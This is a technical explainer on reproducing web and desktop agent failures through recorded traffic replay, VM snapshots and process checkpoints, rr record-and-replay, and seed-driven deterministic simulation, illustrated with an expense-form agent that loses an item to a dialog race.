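Replaying recorded traffic runs the page's scripts again in the browser, so menus open and buttons respond. Recorded traffic is therefore more useful for replay than the page snapshots in a Playwright trace, which a developer can only look at.

One of the two common file formats for recorded traffic, HTTP Archive (HAR), stores a page's requests and responses as JSON text, with their headers, cookies, content and timings. The makers of two browser debugging tools, HttpWatch and Firebug, agreed on the format so that each wouldn't need its own (Souders, 2009, *HTTP Archive Specification*). W3C, the main standards body for the web, later drafted a specification but abandoned it before publication. Many tools still use HAR, and developers can edit a stored response by hand.

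A Web ARChive (WARC) file is a series of records, each with a header giving its date, type and length, followed by its content. The Library of Congress page *WARC, Web ARChive file format* lists eight record types, including requests, responses and "revisit" records for content the archive already holds. WARC has been an international standard since 2009, and ISO's *Information and documentation — WARC file format* (2017) also covers traffic other than web pages, such as the lookups that turn site names into network addresses. WARC suits large collections because it avoids storing duplicates, but HAR is usually more convenient for a single failed run.

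Some replay tools also change the page. According to its *Rewriter* documentation, pywb, an open-source program for replaying web archives, rewrites the links in a page to point to the archive, except when it runs as a proxy. Running it as a proxy is better for an agent, since the agent may read the addresses.

### A timestamp that breaks the match

Many pages add the current time to an address so that the browser fetches fresh data instead of reusing an old copy. Suppose the expense form does this when it loads the list of saved items, and the developer replays the run a week later:

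| When | Address requested | Stored response |
|---|---|---|
| Recording, claim opens | /items?claim=482&_=1780000012345 | Empty list |
| Recording, taxi fare saved | /items?claim=482&_=1780000040210 | List with the taxi fare |
| Replay, claim opens | /items?claim=482&_=1780604812345 | No match |

The last number is the time in milliseconds, so it never matches. The list fails to load, and the agent sees an error that wasn't in the original run.

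A normalising rule fixes this by removing the "_" parameter before building the key, so all three requests have the key "GET /items?claim=482". pywb's *Fuzzy Match Rules* (2014) describes a rule of this kind that applies to every site. pywb looks for an exact match first and uses the rule only if it finds none.

The rule gives the two recorded responses the same key, but the replay still has to return the empty list first and the list with the taxi fare second. According to its *Options* page, the widely used recording proxy mitmproxy removes each response from the pool after using it, unless the developer allows reuse. This should keep the two lists in order as long as the page makes the same number of requests as before. Playwright's *Mock APIs* page says that if several recorded responses match, Playwright picks the one whose request headers match best, which doesn't help when the headers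 are identical.

A rule can also remove too much. If it dropped the claim number, a request for claim 483 would return the items in claim 482. In the forum thread *Server replay with POST*, a mitmproxy user describes running into both errors. With strict matching, none of the recorded POST requests matched. When the user set mitmproxy to ignore the data sent, every POST to the same address got the first recorded response. It is better to ignore only the fields whose changes don't matter, and mitmproxy has a setting that does this for ordinary web forms.

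Some values match the recording without a rule. If the recording includes the login, the replay gives the browser the original session cookie, and the browser sends it back with later requests. Random numbers that the page generates itself will differ unless the developer also controls the page's random number generator.

Response times matter too. Suppose the page sends the server a request about the session 300 ms before the step 7 screenshot, and the server takes 700 ms to reply. The dialog opens 400 ms after the screenshot, as in the original example. If a replay returned the stored reply immediately, the dialog would appear in the screenshot and a live model would dismiss it. To reproduce the race, the replay must delay the reply by the recorded 700 ms.

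Playwright's HAR replay doesn't cover requests handled by a service worker, a script that runs in the background and can answer requests for the page. RubyDoc.info's *Method* page for this function recommends blocking service workers. If the session warning arrives over a WebSocket, a connection that lets the server send messages at any time, the developer has to write code to send the recorded message at the right moment.

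### Writing the rules automatically

Finding the changing fields by hand is manageable for one site but slow for thousands. Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *WEBLICA*, describe a system from Apple that automates the work to build training environments for web agents. They wanted to avoid training on live sites, where timeouts and bot detection interrupt runs. The system prepares each site in four stages:

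1. An agent attempts a task on the live site while the system records all the traffic.
2. The system plays the session back and collects the requests that find no match. It compares each one with similar recorded requests to see which fields changed.
3. It uses these reports to generate rules for the site. It also generates made-up responses for requests that don't affect the task, such as those sent to visitor-tracking services.
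4. It plays the session back again with the network completely cut off, to check that the recording is sufficient.

When a request still doesn't match exactly, Weblica tries progressively looser matches. This keeps more sessions running, but a loose match can return the wrong page without any error. A developer using the same technique for debugging should log how each request was matched and check the loose matches first.

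Kar and colleagues started with a pool of tasks covering 146,000 websites and ended with 15,600 recorded environments, each with a task. They kept a session only if the agent completed its task using the recorded responses. This filter makes sense for training because it removes broken recordings and gives each task at least one route to success.

However, it makes the collection much less useful for studying failures. If the expense claim went through this filter, it would keep the seven good runs and discard the three bad ones. The filter also favours easy tasks. Suppose a pool contains 100 tasks that the agent completes 90% of the time and 100 that it completes 10% of the time. With one attempt at each, about 90 of the first group and 10 of the second would pass. The agent's average success rate would be 50% on the original pool but 82% on the remaining tasks, even though the agent hadn't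 changed. Sites that often fail to load, or that behave in ways that are hard to record, would also be underrepresented.

When a new agent fails in one of these environments, it may only have taken a route the recording doesn't cover. A team collecting failures should therefore keep the failed sessions and accept a recording if its replay reproduces the original failure.

### How much of the page's behaviour survives

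A replay can load without errors and still behave differently from the live page. Hantke, Snyder and colleagues (2025) measured this difference on popular websites in *Web Execution Bundles*. They visited each site once with a modified Chromium browser, sending its traffic through two proxies that recorded the same visit as a HAR file and a WARC file. During the visit, they counted how often the page's scripts called two groups of browser functions, one for handling styles and one for passing messages between parts of a page. They then replayed both files and counted the calls again.

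The comparison covered 8,150 sites and 42,179 separate counts, each for one function on one site.

| Compared with the live visit | HAR replay | WARC replay | .web log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of calls | 54% | 54% | 93% |
| Fewer calls | 42% | 42% | 0.4% |
| More calls | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| Average difference across sites | 13.9% | 13.3% | 0.7% |

Nearly half of the counts changed in the HAR and WARC replays, but even a function called 99 times instead of 100 counts as a mismatch. The average difference of 13% to 14% gives a better idea of how much behaviour was lost.

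The 93% in the .web column comes from a log of the live visit, not from a replay. A .web file contains this detailed log of what the browser did, along with a HAR file and a screenshot. The log is good evidence for finding out which script opened a dialog, for example, but an agent can't interact with it.

Hantke and colleagues attribute much of the loss to content that depends on a live exchange with a server. Sites using Cloudflare's bot protection tended to make fewer calls in the replay. In another case, the live page loaded an advertisement after a few seconds, while the replay showed only a static logo. Replays also made some extra calls, which the researchers attribute to stored responses arriving without network delay.

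Many of the missing calls wouldn't matter to an agent filling in a form, but the missing advertisement is more worrying. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, a late advertisement could spoil a click on the Forbes homepage, and a replay without the advertisement would hide that bug. Rules like Weblica's might recover some of the lost behaviour, but they can't supply an advertisement that isn't in the recording.

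The browser can cause differences too. Until around 2015, Chromium ran scripts that a secure page loaded over an insecure connection. A 2010 recording of such a page therefore behaves differently in a current browser, even if every response is available. The developer should replay traffic in the browser version that recorded it.

### When the agent leaves the recording

A recording contains responses only to the requests that the browser made at the time. In the bad expense run, the click on "Discard" closed the panel, and the browser never sent a request to save the hotel bill. The recording is enough to reproduce that mistake. But if the developer fixes the agent so that it notices the dialog and clicks "Stay signed in", the browser will send a request to extend the session, and the recording has no response to it. Even if it did, the agent's next click, on "Save item", would send the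 hotel bill, which has no recorded response either.

The developer could add responses from one of the seven good runs. This might work for the session request, but the save response could contain a different claim number or an item that doesn't exist in the replayed claim. Someone would have to make the two recordings consistent by hand.

Long tasks are especially hard to cover with a recording. If each step has a 1% chance of producing an unrecorded request, 89% of 12-step runs stay within the recording, but only 4% of 318-step runs do. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li et al., 2025) avoids much of this problem by using websites that record well and short tasks, such as choosing a date, that a person can finish in 1 to 20 actions. Three people tried 60 of the tasks based on real sites and completed 87% on average. They had the most trouble with long texts and answers in a required format, which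 suggests that missing pages weren't the main obstacle.

The safest way to handle an unrecorded request is to stop the run and report the request. The run is still valid evidence up to that point, but its outcome is unknown. In a comparison of two agents, counting stopped runs as failures would penalise an agent for finding a different route. Leaving them out also skews the comparison, because the remaining runs are those that stayed close to the recording. It is best to report the number of stopped runs separately and, if there are many, extend the recording.

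Stopping the whole run at an unmatched request usually takes extra code. Playwright cancels the request, but the page and the agent continue. Srivastava and colleagues' server displays an error. In both cases the agent may respond sensibly to a fault the real site never had. The result then shows how the agent handles errors, but not whether it would have finished the original task.

A replay can also fetch the missing response from the live site, as mitmproxy does by default. The agent then sees a mixture of the old site and the current one. The run is no longer repeatable, because the live server may not recognise the recorded session and its responses may change. If the request that submits the expense claim contains a new random number and so doesn't match the recording, mitmproxy could also forward it and file the claim again. To prevent this, the developer should set the proxy to block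 unmatched requests and cut off network access as well.

The replay could instead invent a response or substitute a similar one. The travel-planning tools in *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) look up things like hotels and trains in a store of more than 250,000 real records. When a search isn't in the store, the system falls back on retrieving stored records, so the run can stay offline. A team that uses substitute responses should log them separately from recorded ones, so it can tell which runs depended on them.

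An invented response keeps the run going, but a wrong guess can make the result wrong too. If a replay invents a train that doesn't exist, an impossible itinerary may look fine. In the expense form, an invented "Item saved" message would let the agent finish, even if the real server would have rejected the hotel bill for lacking a receipt. Inventing a reply to a visitor-tracking request is much safer, as long as nothing on the page depends on it. For anything the agent reads or changes, invented responses are useful for exploring what might happen, but they can't show that a fix works.

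Recorded traffic also has no database for a grader to inspect. For the expense claim, the grader could check whether the browser sent a correct request to save the hotel bill, but not whether the server would have accepted it. WARC-Bench checks the page's state, its URL or the agent's answer.

### Recordings, self-hosted copies and live sites

A self-hosted copy runs the site's software on a machine the team controls. It can respond to requests that nobody recorded. It also keeps changes, so if an agent saves a hotel bill, the bill appears on the next page. WebArena provides several such sites, including a shop and a forum. One task can affect the next unless the team resets the site, usually by restoring a saved copy of the server's state.

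The main drawback of hosting copies of websites is the effort needed to build and run each one. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports that WebArena's copy of Wikipedia alone takes up 89 GB. Teams also can't get the server software for most commercial sites, so their substitutes tend to be simpler than the originals and cover only a few kinds of site.

Ishmam and Marino's benchmark, TimeWarp, uses self-hosted sites to study how changes to a website affect agents. It has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions based on designs from different periods of the web. The versions differ in layout, search and the steps needed to complete a task, and some of the modern ones have pop-up advertisements. The goals and the underlying data stay the same, so a change in an agent's success rate should come from the change in the site. The benchmark has 231 goals, or 1,386 tasks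 across all six versions. Agents that worked from screenshots were vulnerable to the changes.

A developer could use the same design to find out whether a failure depends on a particular layout, which a recording of only one layout can't show. If the agent lost the hotel bill in only one version of a self-hosted expense form, the placement of the dialog or its buttons would be a likely cause.

Weblica keeps some state with less infrastructure. Kar and colleagues had a coding agent write about 2,800 small websites that store values, such as the items in a shopping cart, in the browser. These sites have no server database, so they are simpler than WebArena's, but they can handle tasks that are hard to replay from recorded traffic. The researchers trained a model separately on the written sites and on recorded ones, then tested it on live sites. After training on the written sites, it completed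 39.2% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of everyday web tasks, compared with 35.3% after training on the recorded ones. On the shopping benchmark DeepShop, it did slightly better after training on the recorded sites, 35.8% to 34.2%. Both kinds of site are evidently realistic enough for useful training, but a debugging replay must match the original site much more closely.

Live evaluation is the most realistic option because the agent uses the actual site, but it is also the hardest to repeat because the site can change or block the agent at any time. Recording can make the grading more stable. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) tests agents that search the live web and cite their sources. Before grading, it saves the text and a screenshot of every cited page, so the grader can check a price even if it changes later. When a site blocks the automated visit, a person can open the page and save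 it. This preserves the evidence for the answer but not the other pages the agent visited.

| | Recorded traffic | Self-hosted copy | Live site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | High on the recorded route, except for content that needs a live server | Depends on how closely the copy matches the original | Highest |
| Ability to hold state | Only the changes in the recording | Yes, until the team resets it | Yes, but the team usually can't reset it |
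| Stability over months | High with the same browser, though the real site moves on | High if the team fixes the software and data | Low |
| Response to a new route | None, unless the tool goes live or invents one | Works if the copy has the feature | Works, with real consequences |

For a failure on a public website, recorded traffic is often the only practical way to keep the page as it was. The company owns the expense form, so the developer can do better by using the recording to reproduce the lost hotel bill, then testing the repaired agent on a private copy of the form, where "Stay signed in" and "Save item" both work.

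## Saving, restoring and recording the whole machine

To test a repaired agent on the private copy of the expense form, the developer needs the machine as it was at step 7, with the hotel bill typed in and the dialog about to appear. The developer can restore a snapshot from that moment or use prefix re-execution, in which the harness restores the starting state and repeats the recorded actions from steps 1 to 6 without calling the model. From step 7, the developer can start a continuation, a live run in which the model chooses the remaining actions.

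### What a snapshot contains

A virtual machine snapshot contains the machine's memory, its disk, and the state of its processor and simulated devices. OSWorld's starting snapshots, for example, include open applications, files and the window layout (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026). After a restore, every program continues from where it was. If the machine's clock also resumes from the saved time, a timer that had 400 ms left still has 400 ms left.

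A process checkpoint covers only selected programs. CRIU, an open-source tool for Linux, saves a group of running processes with their memory, threads and open file handles. It doesn't save the operating system's kernel or the files on disk, so another tool has to save the files at the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) warns against restoring only the memory or only the files. If the files go back to an earlier step and the memory doesn't, a program continues with file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk.

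Desktop programs also depend on a display server, which draws their windows and passes them clicks and keystrokes. If the checkpoint doesn't include the display server, restoring the programs won't restore the window positions, clipboard and pending input. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for copying live desktops that avoids this by running the display server and the applications in one container, an isolated group of processes that shares the host machine's kernel.

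The harness usually runs outside the machine, so after restoring the machine to an earlier step, it has to return the model's conversation to that step too. Otherwise the conversation will include actions whose effects have disappeared.

### What stays outside

Suppose the developer restores the step 7 snapshot a day after the bad run, with the form still on the company's server. The browser shows the unfinished claim, but the server received the submitted claim at step 12, and the user's login has expired. Clicking "Save item" would probably produce a login page or an error. The machine's clock may also jump to the present, depending on the virtual machine software. The session timer could then fire immediately, and the dialog would appear before the agent's first screenshot.

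Open network connections are also a problem, because a server can't safely treat two copies of a machine as the same client. When TClone copies a desktop, it closes connections to outside servers, so each copy has to reconnect, but it preserves connections between programs inside the container.

Some systems try to undo changes on outside servers. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines local snapshots with compensating actions, which are further requests that reverse earlier ones. For example, before an agent changes a database, Planarian saves the original rows so it can restore them. In tests on system and database administration, Planarian added 1% to 3% to completion time. But it covers only requests that go through the model context protocol, a common interface between agents and outside services. A computer-use agent that changes a database by clicking in a web form would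 bypass it. *ACRFence* (2026) instead logs irreversible calls and returns the recorded response if a restored agent repeats one.

Putting the server inside the snapshot is simpler. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) does this for WebArena's shopping site by running the site, its database and the browser in the same container. The developer can do the same with the private copy of the expense form, so one snapshot includes the typed bill, the saved items and the session timer. For sites the team can't host, neither a snapshot nor re-execution can restore the server's old state.

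### The cost of reaching step 200

In the expense claim, re-executing six actions takes less than a minute. A run of 318 actions on a machine with 32 GB of memory, the default for *OSWorld 2.0*, is more demanding. To estimate the cost of returning to the state just after the 200th action, assume the following:

- Re-executing an action takes four seconds, including the benchmark's three-second wait.
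- Restoring a full memory image takes 16 seconds, or 2 GB per second.
- Saving a full image takes 128 seconds. This uses a rate of about four seconds per gigabyte, which the DeltaBox paper attributes to E2B, a company that provides sandboxes for agents.

| Method | Time to reach step 200 | Extra storage | Time added to the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execute all 200 actions | 14 minutes | None | None |
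| Full snapshot after every action | 16 seconds | 10.2 TB | 11.3 hours |
| Full snapshot after every 30th action, then re-execute | 96 seconds | 320 GB | 21 minutes |

The storage column excludes the starting snapshot and changes to the disk. If the harness takes a snapshot every 30 actions, it can reach step 200 by restoring the snapshot from step 180 and re-executing 20 actions.

If the failure depends on timing, the re-execution must also reproduce the model's delays. Adding the mean delay of 6.51 seconds from the study of ten OSWorld tasks brings the time for 200 actions to about 35 minutes.

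Re-executing more actions also creates more chances for error. Huang and colleagues point out that the same calls can have different results because of timing, background activity or remote responses. If each action has a 1% chance of a different result, only 13% of attempts reach the right state after 200 actions, compared with 82% when starting from step 180 and re-executing only the last 20. Re-execution also repeats any effects outside the machine, such as sending an email.

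Pausing the machine for two minutes to save a snapshot could let a session on an outside server expire. A snapshot may also leave out something the run depends on, such as the position of a random number generator. In tests by Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, this omission made restored runs diverge.

A developer who knows which step to study can re-execute the steps before it, compare the screen with the recorded screenshot, and take a snapshot. Every later experiment can start from that snapshot. This one-time setup takes 14 minutes and 32 GB of storage, and it doesn't slow down the original run. The method works only if re-execution can reach the right state, so runs that depend on unpredictable events need snapshots during the original run.

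BunshinRL, a system for training agents, automatically combines snapshots with re-execution. It saves snapshots of some steps, then re-executes the calls made after the nearest snapshot. It does as much of this as possible while the model generates its next reply.

### Checkpoints in milliseconds

Full snapshots are slow because they also save what hasn't changed. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues used to test DeltaBox, an average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. If desktop memory changed at the same rate, saving only the changes after each of 318 actions would take about 1.2 TB instead of 10.2 TB.

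To save file changes, DeltaBox makes the current layer of changes read-only and adds a writable layer on top, so going back means switching layers. To save changes in memory, it makes a frozen copy of the working process. The process and its copy share the same memory until one of them writes to part of it, when the system copies that part. DeltaBox does this while the agent waits for the model, and it also writes the process to disk in the background.

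Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with five other methods on runs that search through many possible solutions to coding problems. Each run saved its state about 26 times and restored it about 28 times. The table shows average times.

| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then re-execute the actions | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| Firecracker virtual machine, saving only changes | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
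| CRIU with file snapshots | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B, saving only changes | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

The actions took only about half of the time in the re-execution row. Restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took most of the rest. In complete searches, saving and restoring took 41.5% of the total time on E2B and 46.3% on CubeSandbox, but only 1% to 2% on DeltaBox.

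These times probably don't carry over to desktops. DeltaBox's fastest restore works only if the process has no other threads or child processes when it makes the frozen copy. An OSWorld environment with Chrome runs about 40 processes, according to the BunshinRL paper. DeltaBox has to restore programs like that from the version it wrote to disk. DeltaBox also leaves out files outside the agent's working folder, which is reasonable for a coding task but not for an agent that can change settings anywhere on the machine.

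TClone was built for desktops. Huang and colleagues tested it with Agent S3 on OSWorld, using an ordinary desktop computer. It copied a running workspace up to 4.9 times as fast as a system based on full virtual machines and up to 3.4 times as fast as CRIU. Making 16 copies took about 10 seconds, compared with more than 50 seconds for CRIU. A developer can easily wait 10 seconds, though that is far longer than milliseconds.

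The copies also use less memory than separate machines. In BunshinRL, each extra copy of an OSWorld environment took about 0.5 GB, half as much as with CRIU, and the original plus 16 copies used 10 GB. This makes it practical to start many continuations from one state. If the expense form ran inside the workspace, the developer could make several copies at the step 7 screenshot and send the recorded click after a different delay in each. Clicks after 100 and 300 ms should save the hotel bill, and clicks after 500 and 2,100 ms should discard it, which would show that the delay decides the outcome.

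### How rr records a program

A developer can use a record-and-replay debugger such as rr to find out how a program got into a particular state. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes how rr records a Linux program and the processes it starts. Like a harness recording, an rr recording contains only what the replay can't recompute.

1. It runs one thread at a time. Threads on different processor cores could otherwise change the same memory in an order that rr couldn't reproduce. rr chooses when to switch threads and records each switch.
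2. It logs the results of system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to read a file, receive network data and so on. The log includes any changes the kernel makes to the program's memory.
3. It logs signals, which are notifications that can interrupt a program between any two instructions. To mark the exact place, rr uses a hardware counter of completed conditional branches, the points where a program chooses between two paths, together with the contents of the processor's registers. A count of instructions would be simpler, but processors sometimes count an interrupted instruction twice.
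4. During replay, the program runs its instructions again, but rr supplies the logged results instead of making the system calls. It delivers each signal and switches threads at the recorded places.

The program's memory and registers therefore match the original throughout the replay. Objects even keep the same memory addresses, so anything a developer learns in one replay remains true in the next.

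rr can also appear to run a program backwards. It restores an earlier checkpoint of the replay, then runs forward to the point the developer wants. Making a checkpoint typically takes less than ten milliseconds. The rr website gives an example from Firefox in which part of a page has the wrong width. The developer asks rr to watch the place in memory that holds the width and run backwards, and rr stops at the line of code that last changed it.

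### What rr costs and where it fails

O'Callahan and colleagues measured rr on five workloads. A slowdown of 1.5 means the program took one and a half times as long as normal.

| Workload | Recording slowdown | Replay slowdown | Log per second of normal running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying files | 1.49 | 0.72 | 19.03 MB |
| Building software | 7.85 | 11.93 | 15.82 MB |
| JavaScript benchmark | 1.79 | 1.56 | 0.08 MB |
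| Firefox form tests | 1.49 | 1.01 | 0.79 MB |
| Samba network test | 1.57 | 1.23 | 6.85 MB |

Building software was slow because a build normally uses several cores at once and starts thousands of short processes. The Firefox tests are closest to a web agent's work. At their rate, a 40-minute run would produce a log of about 1.9 GB, not counting files that rr can store without copying. An agent's browser spends much of its time waiting for the model, so the real log could be smaller.

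*Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) argues that rr records more than some bugs require. It proposes a recorder for the Servo browser that logs only the messages between threads and the order in which the threads run. This should make the log smaller, but a bug that depends on anything else may not recur in the replay.

Recording changes a program's timing. A browser that runs more slowly on one core may show the expense dialog earlier or later relative to the click, so the failure rate could rise or fall from three in ten. The developer has to keep recording runs until one fails. That run then replays exactly, however slow the recording was. rr has a "chaos mode" that varies thread scheduling to make rare failures more likely.

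The hardware counter limits which machines can run rr. The 2017 paper reported that rr couldn't work on ARM processors, but a more recent README lists certain 64-bit ARM chips as supported, along with Intel processors from 2010 onward and certain AMD Zen models. Virtual machines also have to give rr access to the counter. Most cloud providers didn't allow this in 2017, so a team that runs its agents in the cloud should check first.

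rr also can't reliably record memory shared with processes outside the recording, because those processes could change the memory at any time without rr logging the change. O'Callahan (2014) describes this limit as inherent in the design. On an ordinary Linux desktop, programs commonly share memory with the display server, the sound system and the graphics hardware. rr makes programs exchange messages with the display server and sound system instead, and blocks direct access to the graphics hardware. A program that depends on fast graphics may therefore run slowly or look slightly different. For other kinds of sharing, the developer can often add the other process to the recording.

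### Recording the machine or the browser

Some tools record and replay a whole virtual machine. ReVirt, an early example from 2002, logged a machine's inputs so that investigators could replay an intrusion. VMware later added a similar debugging feature to its Workstation product, then discontinued it. PANDA, built on the computer emulator QEMU, lets users replay recordings to study how unfamiliar software works.

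A whole-machine recording includes the kernel and every desktop program, so a developer can trace an event from one program to another. If a pop-up from a backup tool covers the expense form, the developer can investigate both the tool and the browser. However, O'Callahan and colleagues argue that setting up a virtual machine is often inconvenient and that its checkpoints use more resources than those of a few processes, which makes running backwards slower. Recording several processor cores that share memory is also difficult and can be slow, whether the recorder covers one program or a whole machine.

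For web applications, a recorder built into the browser is usually easier to use. rr lets a developer inspect Firefox's C++ code, but the developer of an expense form wants to see the page's JavaScript. The company Replay has its own version of Chromium that records web pages deterministically as they run. Its product Replay QA sends AI agents through a web application, records every session, and uses the recordings to look for the causes of bugs.

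In one of its examples, a search box briefly shows the right results for "tea", then replaces them with results for "te" because the responses arrived in the wrong order. In another, a checkout page displays the discounted price but charges the full one. Screenshots alone rarely explain such application faults. The examples come from the company's product page, which gives no figures for the recorder's overhead or for how often the product finds the right cause.

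### When the agent acts differently

In a replay of the bad expense run, the browser receives the original click at the original point and discards the hotel bill again. The developer can work backwards to the timer that opened the dialog, or look at the code behind "Discard". But the log, like recorded web traffic, has no responses for a repaired agent that clicks "Stay signed in" instead.

The developer can't simply switch an rr replay to live execution at that point. During replay, rr doesn't open the files and network connections the program used, and its checkpoints contain only what the replay needs. A snapshot or a re-executed prefix can support a live continuation because the programs on the machine can still read files, contact servers and respond to new clicks.

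A recorder such as rr is mainly useful to an agent evaluator when the application seems to be at fault. Few of the failures in *CUADebug* came from the environment or tools, so recording every run this way would usually waste time. It makes more sense to check the harness log first, then record further runs if the application looks responsible. For example, if an agent clicked "Save item" with no dialog in the way and the bill still disappeared, the developer would have good reason to record the browser.

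## Building a simulated environment driven by a seed

A recording can repeat one failure, but it can't respond to a click that the original agent never made or show which other delays would have lost the hotel bill. Deterministic simulation testing can do both if the developer controls the whole environment. A test program draws every random choice, delay and fault from one seed, runs the system, and checks whether stated properties hold. It repeats this with many seeds and saves the seed of any run that fails. Rerunning the same code with that seed reproduces the failure.

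During a replay, the inputs to a run come from a file. In a simulation, the environment computes them. If *s* is the seed, *g* is the simulator's code and *h*ₖ₋₁ is the state of the system just before input *k*, then

*x*ₖ = *g*(*s*, *k*, *h*ₖ₋₁)

Each input *x*ₖ can depend on what the system has just done, so a simulated server can respond to "Stay signed in" even if no earlier run clicked it. A new seed produces new inputs and may reveal a new failure. But a simulation doesn't start from a real run. If a user's claim loses its hotel bill, a recording contains that run, whereas a developer using a simulation has to hope that some seed creates the same conditions.

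### How FoundationDB tests itself

Antithesis' *Deterministic simulation testing* page traces practical use of the method to about 2010, when Amazon Web Services and the makers of FoundationDB, a distributed database, both adopted it. Will Wilson, who worked on FoundationDB and later co-founded the testing company Antithesis, described the method in a 2014 talk at the Strange Loop conference. The 2021 paper *FoundationDB* describes it more fully.

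The developers built the simulator before the database. The simulator runs a whole cluster of database servers in one single-threaded process. The database code accesses the network, disk, clock and random number generator only through an interface, which uses the real versions in production and simulated ones in tests. The developers also extended C++ so that many tasks could take turns on one thread in a repeatable order.

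The simulator keeps a list of upcoming events and moves its clock straight to the next one instead of waiting. According to FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* page, this typically makes a simulation about ten times as fast as real time, and the team runs tens of thousands of simulations every night.

During a run, the simulator crashes machines and whole data centres, delays or cuts network connections, and corrupts data that hasn't safely reached the disk. The team tunes the fault rates because too many faults would keep the database in a narrow range of states. In simulation only, the database code also creates unusual conditions by sometimes returning an unnecessary error or delaying an operation that is normally fast. The developers call this "buggification". Each run switches on a random subset of these behaviours, so different seeds test different combinations.

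FoundationDB's developers credit the simulator with letting a small team rewrite major parts of the database safely. They also report that Apple's CloudKit service has run the database for more than 500,000 disk-years without corrupting any data. When a bug first appeared in production, they almost always improved the simulator until it could reproduce the bug before they started debugging. In the simulator, they could add logging without changing the order of events, which is rarely possible when debugging a timing bug on real machines.

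TigerBeetle, another distributed database, has a similar simulator. *What's the big deal about Deterministic Simulation Testing?* (2024) explains that TigerBeetle's developers can start a batch of runs with unusually slow disks or unusually frequent data corruption. A team using real hardware might wait years to see some of those combinations.

### Which delays lose the hotel bill

For the expense claim, the developer runs the form in a simulation that controls the browser's clock and the company's server. The simulation repeats the bad run up to the screenshot at step 7, then draws the dialog's delay after that screenshot uniformly from 0 to 7 seconds. The click arrives 2.1 seconds after the screenshot. The bill disappears whenever the dialog opens before the click, so 30% of seeds fail (2.1/7). If the dialog opens later, the form has already saved the bill.

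Ten invented seeds might give these results:

| Seed | Dialog's delay | Hotel bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.31 s | Saved |
| 2 | 0.40 s | Lost |
| 3 | 3.92 s | Saved |
| 4 | 1.87 s | Lost |
| 5 | 6.64 s | Saved |
| 6 | 2.58 s | Saved |
| 7 | 4.47 s | Saved |
| 8 | 0.95 s | Lost |
| 9 | 6.02 s | Saved |
| 10 | 3.16 s | Saved |

The longest delay that lost the bill is 1.87 seconds and the shortest that saved it is 2.58, so the limit lies between them. The developer can now set the delay directly instead of drawing it. The midpoint, about 2.23 seconds, saves the bill, so the limit is between 1.87 and 2.23 seconds. After ten such halvings, the developer knows the limit to within a millisecond. The limit matches the time of the click, which is strong evidence of a race between the click and the dialog.

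The 30% failure rate is less informative because it depends on the range of delays the developer chose. If the simulator drew delays from 0 to 14 seconds, only 15% of seeds would fail, but delays from 0 to 2.1 seconds would still cause failures. The simulated rate can be used to estimate the rate in real use only if the simulated delays are distributed like real ones.

Suppose the simulator also varies the click's timing, drawing its delay after the screenshot uniformly from 1 to 5 seconds. About 43% of seeds now fail, and a dialog delay of 3 seconds loses the bill in only some runs. If the developer plots each run by its two delays, the failures all lie on one side of the line where the delays are equal.

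A narrower window takes more seeds to find. If only a 7-millisecond range of delays caused the failure, one seed in 1,000 would trigger it. By the formula for reruns, the developer would need to try 2,995 seeds for a 95% chance of reproducing it.

### Stating what must be true

A simulator needs a property to check in each run. For the expense claim, the main one could be:

*If the agent reports success, the database contains exactly one taxi fare and one hotel bill, both with the right amounts.*

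Requiring "exactly one" also catches an agent that retries and claims the taxi twice. But an agent that never reports success would always satisfy this property, so the developer needs a second one. For example, it could require the agent to finish the claim within 20 steps of the last fault. FoundationDB's simulator includes a similar test, which breaks the database badly enough to stop it working, returns the simulated hardware to a usable state, and checks that the database recovers.

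A third property could apply to every click:

*The element under the click is the one that the model saw at that position in its last screenshot.*

This turns Jiang and colleagues' binding condition into a test. The test fails at step 7, while the first property fails only after the agent submits the claim. It would also flag some harmless clicks, so it works better as a warning than as a reason to fail the run.

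The developer also has to check that the seeds create the conditions they want to test. Wilson warns in *What's the big deal about Deterministic Simulation Testing?* that it is "terrifyingly easy" to build a simulator that seems busy but explores few of the system's possible states. FoundationDB's developers can mark a condition in the code and count how many runs reach it. For the expense form, the developer could count the runs in which the dialog is open when the step 7 click arrives. If the developer had drawn delays from 3 to 7 seconds, every seed would pass and the count would be zero.

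### Running software that nobody can rewrite

FoundationDB's method requires control of all the code. Its developers replaced ZooKeeper, a widely used coordination program, with their own program partly because they couldn't simulate software written by others. A company could perhaps rewrite its expense form this way, but it couldn't rewrite Chrome, and it has no access to the source code of most commercial applications.

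Even with the source code, some sources of randomness can be hard to spot. *Deterministic simulation testing for async Rust*, by the data-streaming company S2, describes how the company built a simulator from existing libraries and then found failures it couldn't reproduce. The causes included timestamps in web requests and a standard data structure that randomises its order for security. S2 had to replace the operating system functions that supply the time and random numbers. Its automated tests now run the same seed twice and compare the detailed logs. This would be a good first test for an expense-form simulator.

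Antithesis avoids rewriting the software by making the computer underneath it deterministic. A hypervisor is a program that runs virtual machines. The company modified an existing one, FreeBSD's bhyve, so that the same inputs always take the virtual machine through the same sequence of states. Pshenichkin, in *So you think you want to write a deterministic hypervisor?*, describes the main parts of the design:

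- *One core.* Each virtual machine runs on one processor core, for the same reason that rr runs one thread at a time. A 48-core processor runs 48 separate machines instead. Programs inside a machine still take turns, so race conditions can still occur.
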